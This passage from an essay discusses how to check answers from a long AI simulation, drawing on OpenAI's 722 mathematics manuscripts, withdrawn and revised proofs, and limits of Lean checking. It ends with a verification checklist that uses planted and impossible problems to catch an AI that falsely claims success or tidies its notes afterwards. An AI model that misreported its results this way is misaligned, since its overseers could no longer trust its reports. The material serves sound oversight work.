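Errors in the AI's guesses are a more ordinary problem. Suppose the AI is comparing 1,000 plans that the simulated person would all value at 0, and its estimate for each plan has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be above 3, so the AI will choose that plan and expect far too much from it. If some of the plans are instead disasters that the AI has badly overestimated, choosing the highest estimate makes it more likely to pick one of them. The AI can correct for this if it knows how large its errors tend to be, but it gets no feedback that would let it learn this.

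### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

Nobody has had to check an answer from a simulated person, but mathematicians recently received more answers from an AI model than they could check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a broad range of new results from an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

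Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the Lean versions cover about 42% of the main results, and that OpenAI acknowledges some of the others could contain errors.

Some errors came to light within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more, partly to correct proofs and partly for such things as citations.

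Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but nobody knows how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

The withdrawn manuscripts are a warning for a long simulation, because its later work depends on its earlier work. If the copy makes a sign error in year 30, it could build on that error for the next nine centuries.

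A Lean check has limits too. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a file can assume extra axioms or contain a placeholder where part of the proof should be. Both are fairly easy to check for. It is harder to tell whether the Lean statement means the same as the claim in the title, because a person has to read both and decide.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

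A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code didn't match the written proof, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably correct, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

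In October, OpenAI announced what it said was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. A committee of physicists withheld the document while they assessed it, and later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak kind of existence. According to the post, the official description of the prize problem also requires proof of further properties. If the criticism is right, the announcement can be misleading even if every step of the proof is valid.

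Mathematicians also struggle to understand some of the proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the model's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist. He was glad to have the result but didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

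Kim can use such a theorem if it is true. An employer with an equally obscure alignment scheme would be worse off, because most of the scheme's claims probably couldn't be stated in Lean.

### A checklist for the answer

The employer can learn a good deal about an answer without repeating the thousand years of work.

- Do independent runs agree? Suppose each run has a 60% chance of finding the right answer, and the wrong runs are spread evenly over 20 different wrong answers. If two runs agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If all the wrong runs make the same mistake, the figure is only 69%, so the runs should use different people, libraries and starting points. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the company's results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A second run that reached the same result by another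 route would be useful evidence for a proof without a Lean version. For philosophical questions, Wei Dai has suggested simulating thousands of civilisations and using simple programs to count their answers before anyone reads the arguments. Someone who reads a very persuasive argument first may no longer be able to judge it.

- Does the copy pass planted tests? As in the thirty-year trial, the employer can mix in solved problems whose solutions are missing from the copy's library. Mathematicians did something similar to AI systems with First Proof, which Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, describes as ten unpublished research problems from their own work. Even so, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Some of the planted problems should be impossible, such as a request to prove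 a false statement. If the copy wrongly claims success on a fifth of the problems it can't solve, ten impossible ones have about an 89% chance of exposing it.

- Can a stranger follow the record? It should include failed approaches as well as the final argument. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model couldn't solve, and the company released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups. The employer can use saved states of the simulation to confirm that the copy wrote its notes at the time and didn't tidy them up afterwards. Reviewers with little time should start with the places where the copy changed a definition, since a mistake there affects everything that follows.

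- How many flaws have the reviewers missed? Two reviewers can work separately and compare their lists. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's flaws. If the second reviewer finds about half of all flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together they have found 16, which leaves about four. Both reviewers will tend to miss the same difficult flaws, so the real number is probably higher. An employer who still expects undiscovered flaws on the last day has a good reason to postpone switching the AI system on.
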